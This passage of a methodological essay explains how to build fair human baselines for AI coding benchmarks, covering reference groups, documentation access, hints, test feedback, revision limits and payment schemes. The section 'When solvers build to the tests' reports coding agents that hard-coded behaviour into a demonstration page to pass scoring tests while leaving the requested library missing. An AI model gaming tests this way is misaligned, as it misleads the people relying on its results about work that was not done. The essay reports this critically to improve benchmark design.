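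Luck alone can push the highest score in a group well above that engineer's true ability. Suppose ten engineers each attempt the same 50 tasks, and each has a 70% chance of solving any task. Their average will be close to 70%, but the highest of the ten scores will typically be about 80%. A designer who reports 80% as the best engineer's ability will overstate it by ten points. To avoid this, the designer can pick the best engineer from the results on half the tasks and report that person's score on the other half. In this example, the reported score would be about 70%.

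The reference should depend on the claim. A model that beats the average engineer may still be worse than many engineers, so the best human score is the safer reference for a claim that a model has surpassed people. In *TasteVal*, the strongest model, Opus 5.5, matched even the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, so its lead over the average expert would have been at least as large. For a claim that models remain below human level, the average is the stricter test, because a model can fall short of the best engineer and still outperform most engineers.

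Measured times also depend on which engineers are chosen and how their times are combined. METR (2026) says that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than its contractors. It combines several people's times on a task with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. Using the ordinary mean would raise the averages by about 25%. METR also repeated its analysis using only the fastest person's time on each task, then only the slowest. The trend in model progress stayed largely the same, as one would expect if the change made all tasks look shorter or longer by a similar factor. However, using faster or slower people could still change the result of a comparison between one model and one group of people.

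### A comparison with the top ten

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the reference group matters. The study compared nine AI models with people at software reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code. It reused the two programs and the human results from Basque and colleagues. One program, RPC, is a server with its own communication protocol, and the other, Secrets, stores encrypted files. Solvers had to explain how to obtain a protected piece of text, and their explanations earned up to seven points for the facts they identified.

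Basque and colleagues recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts. Their participants included students, researchers from eight universities and experts from six cybersecurity companies. Each received a $50 gift card for finishing both programs, whether or not their answers were right. The group was varied and had relevant experience, but it was not a random sample of the profession.

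Doria and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could match the strongest analysts. They ranked all 48 participants on each program by score divided by time, rather than relying on self-described expertise. In the earlier study, this measure had distinguished self-described experts from novices. The ten people with the highest rates became the reference group, and they compared this group with the models on score alone. Each model attempted each program five times.

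| Group or model | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| All 48 people | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Using the top ten participants instead of the average of all 48 raises the human score from 60% to 96% on RPC and from 46% to 79% on Secrets. The figures for all 48 are weighted averages of the three groups the study reports.

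The statistical test is for whether a model is "non-inferior within one rubric point". Let D be the model's mean score minus the top group's mean score. The null hypothesis is that the model is at least one point worse (D ≤ −1). The model counts as non-inferior only if this hypothesis is rejected at the 5% level, which means that the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for D is above −1. A model can therefore score lower than the top group and still pass. The researchers chose one point because it corresponds to one fact in the rubric, and even strong analysts sometimes missed one.

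GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a group. The group passed on Secrets, where it was 0.43 points behind the top ten, with a lower limit of −0.92. It failed on RPC, where it was 1.5 points behind, with a lower limit of −2.21. Its average of 5.2 on RPC was still a full point above the average of all 48 people, so it would have looked better than human if the researchers had compared it with everyone instead of the top ten.

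One point out of seven is also a generous margin for a coding benchmark. It is about 14% of the scale, so if engineers solved 95% of the tasks, a model could pass with any score above about 81%, given enough data.

The top group's scores have two weaknesses. The researchers used the same attempts to choose the top ten and to score them, so some of the ten were probably lucky. Also, Basque and colleagues had given every participant AI help on one of the two programs, chosen at random. Because the ranking covers all 48 people on both programs, it appears to mix assisted and unassisted attempts. AI help nearly doubled the rate at which novices gained points, so it may have put some of them in the top ten. Both weaknesses would tend to make the human reference too high, which makes the three models' success more impressive.

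The larger limitation is that the researchers used only two programs. Both are short, under 500 lines, and neither people nor models could run them. Their source code was public before some of the models' training ended, so the researchers could not rule out that a model had seen it. Five runs show how much a model's answers vary on one program, but not how well it would do on a third. A model that could handle only 70% of such programs would have a 49% chance of handling both of two picked at random.

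The results support only the claim that three models understood these two programs about as well as the ten top-ranked participants did. A model's scores can differ widely even between programs that people find equally hard. Basque and colleagues built the two programs to be similarly difficult and found no significant difference in people's unassisted scores, but Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the smaller models, averaged 2.4 points on Secrets and scored zero on RPC in all five runs.

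## Documentation lookup and domain knowledge

Even a well-chosen engineer will score too low if the designer makes them work from memory. Suppose a task requires reading the text `05/12/2026` as a date, with the day first. Python has a function for this, and the solver describes the format with short codes:

```python
datetime.strptime("05/12/2026", "%d/%m/%Y")   # 5 December 2026
datetime.strptime("05/12/2026", "%d/%M/%Y")   # 5 January 2026, 00:12
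```

In a date format string, `%m` means month and `%M` means minute. Code that uses `%M` for the month can run without an error and return the wrong date. An engineer at work would check the codes in the documentation in under a minute, but one without documentation could confuse them and fail the task. A model has probably seen these codes many times in training, so a ban on lookup handicaps the person more than the model.

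Small memory lapses add up when engineers work without documentation. Suppose an engineer could solve every task with documentation, but remembers any given library function correctly only 90% of the time. If a task needs three functions and the lapses are independent, the chance of remembering all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. With five functions it is 59%. A benchmark designer who barred documentation would report a human score of 73% or 59% for an engineer who could solve every task with it. The real loss would be smaller, because error messages reveal some mistakes, but people clearly do rely on references. In a human study of Exec-CSN, a benchmark built from GitHub code, participants used outside sources on half the examples.

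### What a search can and can't find

| Knowledge | Example | Where an outsider can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | the arguments a function takes | public documentation |
| Of a field | what a financial ratio means | textbooks and websites, though definitions vary |
| Insider | that a column named `A2` holds the names of districts | the organisation's own files or staff |

Engineers can quickly look up most missing technical details with a search engine. Search helps less with knowledge of a field, where the engineer has to realise that a term has a special meaning and then choose among several definitions, so recruiting specialists works better for tasks that need such knowledge.

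METR's contractors lacked insider knowledge, among other context, when they worked on its repository. An engineer can't find this knowledge by searching the public web, so if a task depends on it, the designer has to include it in the task's text or files.

### BIRD's human score with and without hints

The value of domain knowledge is easy to measure in database tasks, because a designer can add or remove a single fact without changing the rest of the task. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions about 95 databases. The solver gets a question in English and writes an SQL query to retrieve the answer. The scoring program checks whether this query returns the same result as the reference query.

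BIRD supplies hints, which Li and colleagues call external knowledge evidence. They sort the knowledge into four kinds. The questions below are shortened. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can need several kinds of knowledge.

| Kind | Share of questions | Example question | What the solver needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric reasoning | 24.5% | What percentage of posts scoring over 20 belong to an elder user? | count the posts whose owner is over 65, divide by all posts scoring over 20, and multiply by 100 |
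| Domain knowledge | 23.6% | Which patients had two or more tests with hematocrit above the normal range? | "above normal" means `HCT > 52` |
| Synonyms | 7.2% | How many clients of the Jesenik branch were women? | "women" means female, stored as `F` |
| Value illustration | 70.1% | How many weekly issuance accounts have a loan under 200,000? | the database stores "weekly issuance" as `POPLATEK TYDNE` |

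These kinds don't reliably indicate what an outsider could find. `POPLATEK TYDNE` is Czech for "weekly fee", so a solver who browsed the stored values with a dictionary could work it out, even though it looks like a private code. The hematocrit question seems to need only ordinary medical knowledge, but it is harder to settle because normal ranges differ between laboratories and between men and women. A doctor could choose a sensible cut-off and still return a different list of patients. The same problem arises with treating everyone over 65 as "elder".

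Li and colleagues reported these scores on the test set of 1,789 questions:

| | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.37% | 92.96% | 20.59 points |
| GPT-4 | 34.88% | 54.89% | 20.01 points |

Hints helped people answer about 368 more questions and removed about three-quarters of their failures, but less than a third of GPT-4's. With the same information on both sides, people led by 37 or 38 points. Comparing people who had hints with a model that had none would have widened the lead to 58 points, and comparing people without hints with a model that had them would have cut it to 17. GPT-4's scores date from 2023 and are now only of historical interest.

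Better models still benefit from hints. *AptMQL-Bench* (Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic, 2026) converts 3,186 BIRD questions for MongoDB, a database system with its own query language. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.38% without hints and 70.34% with them. The questions come from BIRD's public sets and the scoring is more lenient, so these figures can't be compared with BIRD's human scores.

### Who took BIRD's human test

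The leaderboard on BIRD's website describes the people who set the benchmark's 92.96% human score as data engineers and database students. They were the annotators who wrote its queries. To get the job, each had to answer at least nine of ten trial questions correctly.

Li and colleagues split the questions into ten batches. The first eight became the public training and development sets, which hold 10,962 questions. Experts corrected the annotators' mistakes on these batches, and the researchers regarded this as a learning period. The last two batches became the test set. The annotators answered those questions without interruption or help, and their first answers determined the human score.

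These annotators had far more practice than an engineer who meets the benchmark for the first time. They had seen the experts' corrections and could learn how the experts preferred to interpret ambiguous questions. They also helped produce the answer key, because after the test the researchers put the same questions through their usual procedure, in which two annotators write queries independently and experts settle any disagreement. The human score therefore partly measures how often the annotators' own team upheld their first answers.

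Both advantages probably make the 92.96% score higher than an equally skilled newcomer would get. Mistakes in the answer key could have lowered the score. Jin, Choi and colleagues found a 52.8% error rate in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*).

Li and colleagues do not report how many people took the test, how many questions each answered, how long they had or whether they could search the web. They also do not explain how they ran the test without hints. If the same people answered each question twice, the second score benefits from a second attempt. The 72.37% is roughly a score with documentation if test-takers kept the database description files, which spell out abbreviated column names and explain stored codes. Annotators normally had these files. Without them, the result is closer to a score from memory and guesswork.

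The safest reading of 92.96% is as the score well-practised people achieve when given the relevant facts. It is still used as BIRD's human level. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* describes a system, ReViSQL-K2.6, that exceeded this "human proxy" by generating 16 answers per question and taking a majority vote. But it did so on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, an expert-verified benchmark, whereas BIRD's annotators earned their score on BIRD's own test set.

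### When the answer is somewhere in a long document

A hint gives the solver the relevant rule, but engineers more often have to find it in a long document. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) also tested this situation. The benchmark has 1,066 questions drawn from real business queries in a single enterprise setting, and 96% of them need knowledge that is in neither the question nor the database's structure. For instance, a question about revenue growth may depend on how the company defines its fiscal year and which adjustments its managers make.

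For each question, experts in the business wrote the reference query and selected short pieces of evidence that state the key rules. They then built a longer document from this evidence and other business material. The average document length ranges from 3,600 to 5,300 tokens (word fragments) across business areas, very roughly 3,000 to 4,000 English words.

The best system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have appeared since. Liao and colleagues also report a human score, on a sample of 212 questions:

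| What the solver had | Claude Code, all 1,066 questions | Claude Code, sample | Experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and database structure | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| The same plus the long document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| The same plus the selected evidence | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The evidence raised the experts' score by 50 points, more than twice as much as BIRD's hints raised its annotators' score. A designer therefore can't correct a human score for missing knowledge by adding a standard 20 points, because the right correction depends on how much the tasks rely on private rules.

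The experts scored 46% with the document and 84% with the evidence, and this 38-point difference is harder to explain. Since the experts built each document partly from the evidence, it should contain the same rules. The selected evidence also shows which rules matter. Reading 4,000 words takes less than twenty minutes, so an unhurried engineer should be able to make up much of the difference. The experts may have had too little time, but Liao and colleagues do not state how long they had, how many there were or who they were. The 46% is probably too low as an estimate of the human upper bound, and the 84% is a better guide to what people can do once they have found the right rules.

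The experts scored surprisingly high when given only the question. They got 71 questions right, but only about 43 of the 1,066 questions need no outside knowledge. Even if the sample included all of those, at least 28 of the experts' correct answers needed rules that nobody had given them. They must have already known some of the company's conventions or guessed them well. Outsiders might score much lower, since experts without documents still remember what they learned on the job.

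The human score also helps explain the models' failures. On the finance questions, which make up a third of the benchmark, the eight systems averaged 0.1% even with the evidence. Broken tasks may explain part of a score that low, but they can't explain all of it if finance also made up a third of the 212 questions sampled for the experts. The experts missed only 34 of those questions when they had the evidence, so they must have solved at least half of the finance questions in the sample.

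### Time spent remembering

Looking things up and getting used to an unfamiliar test both take time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes METR's review of recordings of 50 human attempts. METR had designed the tasks to need little context, yet people still spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

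On a ten-minute task, that leaves 2.5 to 7.5 minutes for everything else, so recorded times for short tasks depend heavily on how clearly the designer wrote the instructions. A practice task would let people learn the submission procedure before the clock starts. METR started the timer for its tasks of under a minute only after people had read the general instructions.

Permission to search also helps little without enough time to use it. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) tested people on finding obscure facts on Korean websites, giving them up to 30 minutes for each of 60 questions and letting them use any ordinary search engine. They answered 9 correctly and 7 incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44. Coding tasks seldom need such difficult searches, but an engineer who must learn an unfamiliar library under a tight time limit is in a similar position.

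### Choosing a lookup rule

Designers have four main options:

| Rule | What the score measures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | programming skill and memory together | people fail over details they could check in a minute |
| Documentation only | programming with manuals to hand | the designer has to guess which manuals people will need |
| Open web, no AI | programming with everything public except AI | a search may turn up the published solution |
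| AI assistants allowed | a person and a model working together | the result is not an unaided human score |

Estimating the human upper bound requires favourable conditions and one engineer working alone. Open web access without AI is the best option if the designer can block access to the published solutions. If not, an offline copy of the documentation is a good substitute, especially for tasks that use well-documented libraries. Banning all lookup is suitable only for a benchmark meant to test memory.

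*K-BrowseComp* allowed conventional search engines and any public web page, and prohibited ChatGPT, language models with web access and other assistants based on language models. The rules for a coding benchmark should also cover the AI-written summaries that some search engines place above their results, and the AI completion built into many code editors. Otherwise, two participants could both follow the rules and get very different amounts of help.

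The documentation rule for models should match the one for people. A model without web access still has whatever documentation it learned in training, so letting people read the manual partly offsets that advantage. But models also misremember documentation. Li and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT sometimes used `YEAR()`, a MySQL function, in queries for SQLite, which handles dates differently. A model also can't have learned about a library version released after its training. Giving the model the same documentation as the people removes both problems. Training is less likely to help with insider knowledge, so the designer should supply that to both sides or to neither.

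### Searches that turn up the published fix

Web access is riskiest when the tasks come from public projects, as SWE-bench's do. An engineer who pastes an error message into a search engine may land on the original GitHub issue, which often links to the change that fixed it. Installing a newer release of the project can also give the engineer the fix. An engineer who passes this way has only shown that they can find and copy a solution.

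Designers can block the project's repository and its later releases, and supply documentation from before the fix. This won't catch every copy on the web. Unpublished tasks, such as the issues METR took from its own repository, are safer. Recordings help enforce the rules. METR recorded contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and it excluded attempts in which people used prohibited AI tools.

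Participants can also come across a fix by accident while searching in good faith. It makes sense to ask them to report this and to calculate the score in more than one way. Suppose an engineer passes 45 of 50 tasks but saw the fix for 5 of those 45. The raw score is 90%. Counting the 5 as failures gives 80%, which is too low if the engineer would have solved some of them anyway. Excluding them leaves 40 passes out of 45, or 89%, which is fair only if those 5 tasks were about as hard as the others. The true unaided score lies between 80% and 90%, so it is more honest to publish both limits than to choose one.

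### Human scores that include AI help

Some published human baselines come from people who had AI assistance. METR's contractors had AI tools when they attempted RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research engineering tasks in machine learning, and METR warns that this may have biased their scores upwards. METR counted a model as successful if it reached the average of those scores, so any help the contractors got from AI also raised the standard for models.

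*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) compared an agent with people who could use the same model. The benchmark tests the ability to build AI agents for businesses. The solver questions a simulated customer, explores the customer's systems and writes an agent, which the benchmark scores on new cases. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and nobody attempted a task they had written. They had a flexible four-hour limit and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, but could not open the benchmark's repository.

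| Task | The two people's scores | People's average | Opus 4.8 agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
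| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Over the seven tasks, people averaged 0.58 and the agent 0.54. Someone who only submitted what the assistant produced would probably have scored about as well as the agent, so the 0.04 difference is an estimate of what people added to the model. It doesn't show how they would have done alone, or that they are slightly better than Opus 4.8 at this work.

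The figure is weak even as an estimate of what people added. Nearly all of it comes from the invoice task, where the agent's three attempts varied widely, and on the other six tasks people and the agent did about equally well on average. The tools also differed. People could use Claude Code, while the agent ran in software the researchers had written, and Srivastava and colleagues found that models generally scored higher in their own makers' coding tools. People also had hours to work, whereas the agent with Opus 4.8 typically finished in about 13 minutes.

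People were clearly better than the models at finding out what the customer wanted. They uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure, and 59% for Opus 4.8. These requirements are insider knowledge that the solver can get only by asking the simulated customer, and most attempts involved around 20 or more exchanges. When the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the full specification at the start, its score on a stricter measure of reliability rose by 7 points in one setting and 20 in another, though they did not test whether the increases could be due to chance.

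Unlike *AppSci-Bench*, *CentaurEval* (2025) includes a group of people working without AI. Its 45 participants attempted coding tasks either alone or with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and Copilot also attempted the tasks by itself. Each problem appeared equally often in every condition, with different people attempting it each time. Suppose people scored 60% alone and 80% with Copilot, and Copilot scored 70% by itself. Copilot would have raised the people's score by 20 points, and the people would have raised Copilot's by 10. Only the 60% is a human baseline, but the 80% would still be useful to a company that wants to know whether its engineers improve on what the AI produces alone.

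Unaided scores may become harder to interpret as AI tools spread. The participants in *CentaurEval* were computer science students and recent graduates who all regularly used coding agents. People who are out of practice at coding without AI may score lower on unaided tasks than equally experienced engineers did a few years ago. Designers can reduce this problem by giving participants practice tasks without AI and reporting how often participants normally use AI.

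## Attempts and feedback from the tests

Engineers seldom get a program right on the first try. They write a version, run it, read the error message and fix the problem, often several times. In Python, for example, a missing colon at the end of an `if` line stops the whole program from running. An engineer who can run the code will fix this in seconds, but one who has to submit it without running it will score zero on the task.

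A first-submission score measures how often someone's first submitted version is right, and a final score measures how often they succeed after corrections. The difference between the two depends on what people can run before they submit and on what they learn from a failed submission.

### People and GPT-4 on Exec-CSN

*CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) recorded both scores for people and for a model. Its benchmark, Exec-CSN, has 1,931 tasks that GPT-4 adapted from code in 367 GitHub repositories. The solver gets an instruction and some surrounding code, and writes the missing part. Computer science graduate students volunteered to attempt 64 of the tasks and could use any outside source except AI models. After each submission, they saw the test results and could revise their program or give up.

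The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the same 64 tasks. Whenever it failed, they added its program and the test results to the prompt and had it try again. The table shows the share of tasks solved by each stage, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Revisions | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.38% (22) | 40.63% (26) |
| 1 | 43.75% (28) | 50.00% (32) |
| 2 | 57.81% (37) | 51.56% (33) |
| 3 | 60.94% (39) | 57.81% (37) |
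| 4 | 68.75% (44) | 57.81% (37) |
| 5 to 17 | 81.25% (52) | – |

It would be accurate to say that GPT-4 beat the students by 41% to 34%, or that the students beat GPT-4 by 81% to 58%, but both are poor comparisons.

The first is unfair to the students, who had little reason to check their work before submitting because a failed submission carried no penalty. Xie and colleagues noticed that people often submitted short programs early and added the details later, whereas GPT-4 attempted a complete solution immediately. People also made more careless syntax errors. They would probably have scored above 34% if they had known that only the first submission counted.

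In the second comparison, people had up to 17 revisions and GPT-4 had four. With four revisions each, people lead by 69% to 58%, which cuts their lead from fifteen tasks to seven out of 64. A lead that small could be luck. More revisions might have helped GPT-4, although its fourth revision solved no additional tasks.

Even the matched figures don't show how a skilled engineer compares with a model. The participants were students, and they rated 17% of the tasks as solvable only by professionals or with great effort. Each task went to one participant, so a failure may only mean that that participant didn't know the library. Participants used outside sources on half the tasks, while GPT-4 had only its prompt. The GPT-4 results date from early 2024 and are now out of date.

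The pattern for people recurred in a follow-up, *RepoST*, by Xie, Xie and colleagues (2025). They divided 27 tasks among nine students, who solved 33.3% on the first submission and 81.5% in the end. They report that 37.0% of the tasks required more than five submissions, so a limit of five would have cut the final score to 44%, or to 63% if the 37.0% includes the tasks that nobody solved.

### Requirements that only the tests reveal

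Some of the improvement from revising has nothing to do with programming skill. One Exec-CSN task asks for a function that returns a list with one tuple (a fixed group of values) for monitoring a classifier's accuracy. This is the reference solution, with the function's header:

```python
def monitors(self, outputs={}, **kwargs):
    return [('acc', loss.accuracy(outputs)) for loss in self.losses]
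```

The test requires the label `'acc'`, which appears nowhere in the instruction or the surrounding code. The participant's first submission crashed because it called another function without a required argument. The second returned the accuracy without a label. Its error report included the line of the test that checks for `'acc'`, and the third submission passed.

GPT-4 wrote a version that needed two arguments, but the test supplies none. It submitted this program three times despite the error message, and its next version failed in the same way. It had also used the label `"accuracy"`, so it would have failed the test even without the argument error.

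This task isn't well-specified, because an honest solver who can't see the tests can pass only by guessing the label. People learned the missing requirement from the test results. The 81.25% of tasks that people solved may therefore include others that even an excellent engineer would fail if the tests stayed hidden.

Most coding benchmarks let the solver run code but hide the scoring tests until the end. Under that rule, these students would probably have scored between 34% and 81%. The first figure is too low because they submitted unfinished work, and the second is too high because they saw the test results. The study can't narrow the range because nobody attempted the tasks under that rule.

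### How current agents use tests

Current coding agents run code as they work, so the single attempt measured by pass@1 already includes many rounds of checking before the agent submits. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, and the average ranged from 2 to 19 across combinations of agent and model. The fair human equivalent is an engineer who can run code and write tests before submitting once.

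An agent's own checks are much less informative than the scoring tests. Lin and colleagues told two commercial agents not to run tests and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled. Across 200 tasks, this lowered the average score by only 1.25 points, which could be due to chance. Between 81% and 100% of the agents' failed solutions had passed the agents' own checks. For example, an agent that forgets about empty lists may mishandle them in its fix and also leave them out of its test.

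*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of better feedback. GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, submitted a solution and then revised it up to five times. In one condition it received the results of tests that a separate GPT-5.6 agent had written, and in another it received the results of the benchmark's own tests for the requested change.

| Feedback | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
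|---|---|---|
| None after the first submission | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Tests written by another agent | 85.7% | 62.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 89.7% | 73.4% |

Feedback from the benchmark's tests raised scores by 8 points on one benchmark and 12 on the other. Showing people the scoring results and comparing their final score with a model's ordinary pass@1 gives people an advantage that could be just as large.

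Bad feedback can be worse than none. When Tao and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-35B, tests written by another copy of itself, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. Designers who supply practice tests to people should check that a correct solution passes them.

### Five samples are not five revisions

A person's score after four revisions isn't directly comparable to a model's pass@5, even though both involve five submissions. Someone revising a program learns from each failure, but may also cling to a bad first idea. Under pass@5, the model starts afresh each time, with no knowledge of its earlier failures.

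Either independent tries or feedback from the tests can help more, depending on why the model fails. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing a label such as `'acc'`, five independent tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, whereas seeing the failing test once may be enough. If the difficulty is choosing the right algorithm, which the model does 30% of the time, five independent tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but a model that keeps patching its first program could stay close to 30%.

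GPT-4's results suggest that feedback helped it more than repeated attempts did on Exec-CSN. Allowing five independent submissions instead of one raised its score on the whole benchmark by 5.5 points, from 37.2% to 42.7%. Four revisions using feedback raised its score by 17 points on the 64 tasks in the human study. Feedback may not explain all of this difference, because the two sets of tasks differ and the researchers used a sampling setting that made the independent answers fairly similar.

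In other experiments, models did better when they started again than when they saw their failed program. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three small models up to eight retries on basic Python tasks. The smallest solved 74.9% when it started again each time and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. For the largest, the scores were almost equal, at 82.0% and 81.0%. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started again. GPT-4 had also repeated a failed program nearly unchanged on the `'acc'` task.

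*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared two methods on HumanEval: five independent attempts (pass@5), and one attempt followed by four revisions with feedback. Independent attempts were better for the weakest of four models (79.9% against 76.8%), revision was better for two, and the fourth scored 92.7% with both. The sampling settings differed between the two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, no standard correction can convert pass@5 into a score after four revisions, because the direction of the difference varies between models.

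One person also cannot produce a pass@5 score, because people remember their earlier attempts, so their second try is never independent of the first. A designer could have five engineers make one submission each, but that would measure what they can solve as a group. A model revising its own work is the closest match to a person revising theirs.

### When solvers build to the tests

Showing people and models the scoring tests also changes what they try to do. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable software library. The researchers scored the result with 222 tests, which ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

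In six runs without access to the tests, the agents passed 148 to 189 of them and delivered real but incomplete libraries. In another twelve runs, they could run the tests and see which passed, but couldn't read the test code. They used the tests in eleven of these and passed 221 or 222 each time. But in seven of the eleven, they wrote some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. One agent delivered no library.

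These near-perfect scores overstate how much of the requested work the agents did. Ma and colleagues did not test people, but an engineer paid for passing tests would have a similar incentive. Designers who show scoring results to agents or engineers should keep some tests hidden for the final score, or have someone check that the program does what the task requires.

### Matching the conditions

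A fair comparison gives people and models the same number of submissions, the same visible tests and the same stopping rule. A submission here means a program run against the scoring tests. Drafts that the solver checks privately don't count, since engineers and agents both make them.

The number of submissions allowed can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a system that competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the human limit of 50 submissions per problem and scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

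Visible tests also include any feedback the solver gets on a rejected submission. Olympiad contestants see their score on each part of a problem, while ICPC teams learn only whether their program passed everything. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues gave two models five rounds of feedback in each format. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, the models' scores rose by 108 and 158 points between the first round and the fifth. On the ICPC problems, they gained less than one problem out of twelve. Telling people which test failed while telling a model only that its program failed would therefore be a serious mismatch in the comparison.

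A stopping rule specifies when solvers may or must stop and the penalty for a failed submission. ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's penalty time for each rejected submission on a problem it later solves, so teams have good reason to check their work first. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a gold-medal result on the 2025 ICPC problems from a system that generated up to 1,000 solutions per problem. The system solved ten problems, but only eight of them within 100 submissions. A team that solved a problem after 100 rejected submissions would add more than 33 hours to its penalty time in a five-hour contest.

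For a benchmark with hidden tests, the human upper bound should come from one submission per task. Engineers should be able to run their code, write their own tests and use any tests already in the codebase. They should also know in advance that this submission will count, so they don't use it as a trial run.

The designer can then reveal the test results and allow the same fixed number of revisions that the model gets. If an engineer gives up early, the task counts as unsolved at every later stage. This produces two scores from the same engineers, one to compare with pass@1 and one to compare with a model that revises its work. It also identifies tasks that engineers solve only after seeing the test results. The designer should check these tasks for missing requirements.

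## Time limits, payment and giving up

A human score also depends on how long people can work, whether they give up early, and how those attempts are counted. Suppose ten engineers attempt the same task. Three solve it within an hour and three more by the fourth hour. Two are still working when a four-hour limit expires, and two gave up after 30 minutes. The score is 30% with a one-hour limit and 60% with a four-hour limit. Leaving out the two who gave up would raise the four-hour score to 75%. If both had kept working and solved the task in time, the score would have been 80%.

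The 60% figure is correct if those two people left because the task was too hard for them, but too low if they left because other work paid better.

### How METR paid its contractors

METR faced this problem on a large scale when it timed people for its time-horizon research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR hired experienced professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents while METR recorded them.

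The longer tasks came from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, ranging from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to writing fast code for graphics chips. RE-Bench supplied its seven research engineering tasks, each eight hours long. Attempts on the two collections averaged about four and a half hours.

METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. They earned a bonus for completing an HCAST task, and another for completing it faster than other contractors.

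These bonuses suit a study of how long tasks take, because they discourage dawdling. They are much less suitable for measuring how many tasks people can solve, because a speed bonus rewards submitting without a last check, and submitting too early is one of the few mistakes that people can't correct in HCAST tasks.

### Two success rates from one paper

METR's paper gives two totals for these attempts. In the main text, 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together succeeded (51%). In an appendix on HCAST alone, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded (62%).

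The paper doesn't explain how both totals can contain the same 286 successes. The most likely explanation is that the larger total adds the RE-Bench attempts without adding any successes. People had a target score to reach on HCAST tasks, but on RE-Bench they were told to score as high as they could, so their RE-Bench attempts couldn't succeed or fail in the same sense. If this explanation is right, the 51% counts every RE-Bench attempt as a failure and is too low.

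This explanation doesn't account for the whole difference. The two totals are about 98 attempts apart, while the original RE-Bench study reported 71 attempts.

The 62% may also be too low. METR got the 286 successes by removing failed attempts, attempts on HCAST tasks it wasn't using, and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. If the 460 includes all of these, some of the 174 removed attempts weren't failures. If 30 of them were removed for other reasons, for example, the success rate would be 286 out of 430, or 67%.

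Both figures are percentages of attempts rather than tasks, so neither is a benchmark score in the usual sense. A task that six people tried counts six times as much as a task that one person tried. To get a benchmark score, METR would have to calculate the success rate on each task and then average those rates.

### Why skilled people failed

METR found that some people lacked expertise, and that others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. Reviewers saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up, then move to a task with higher expected earnings.

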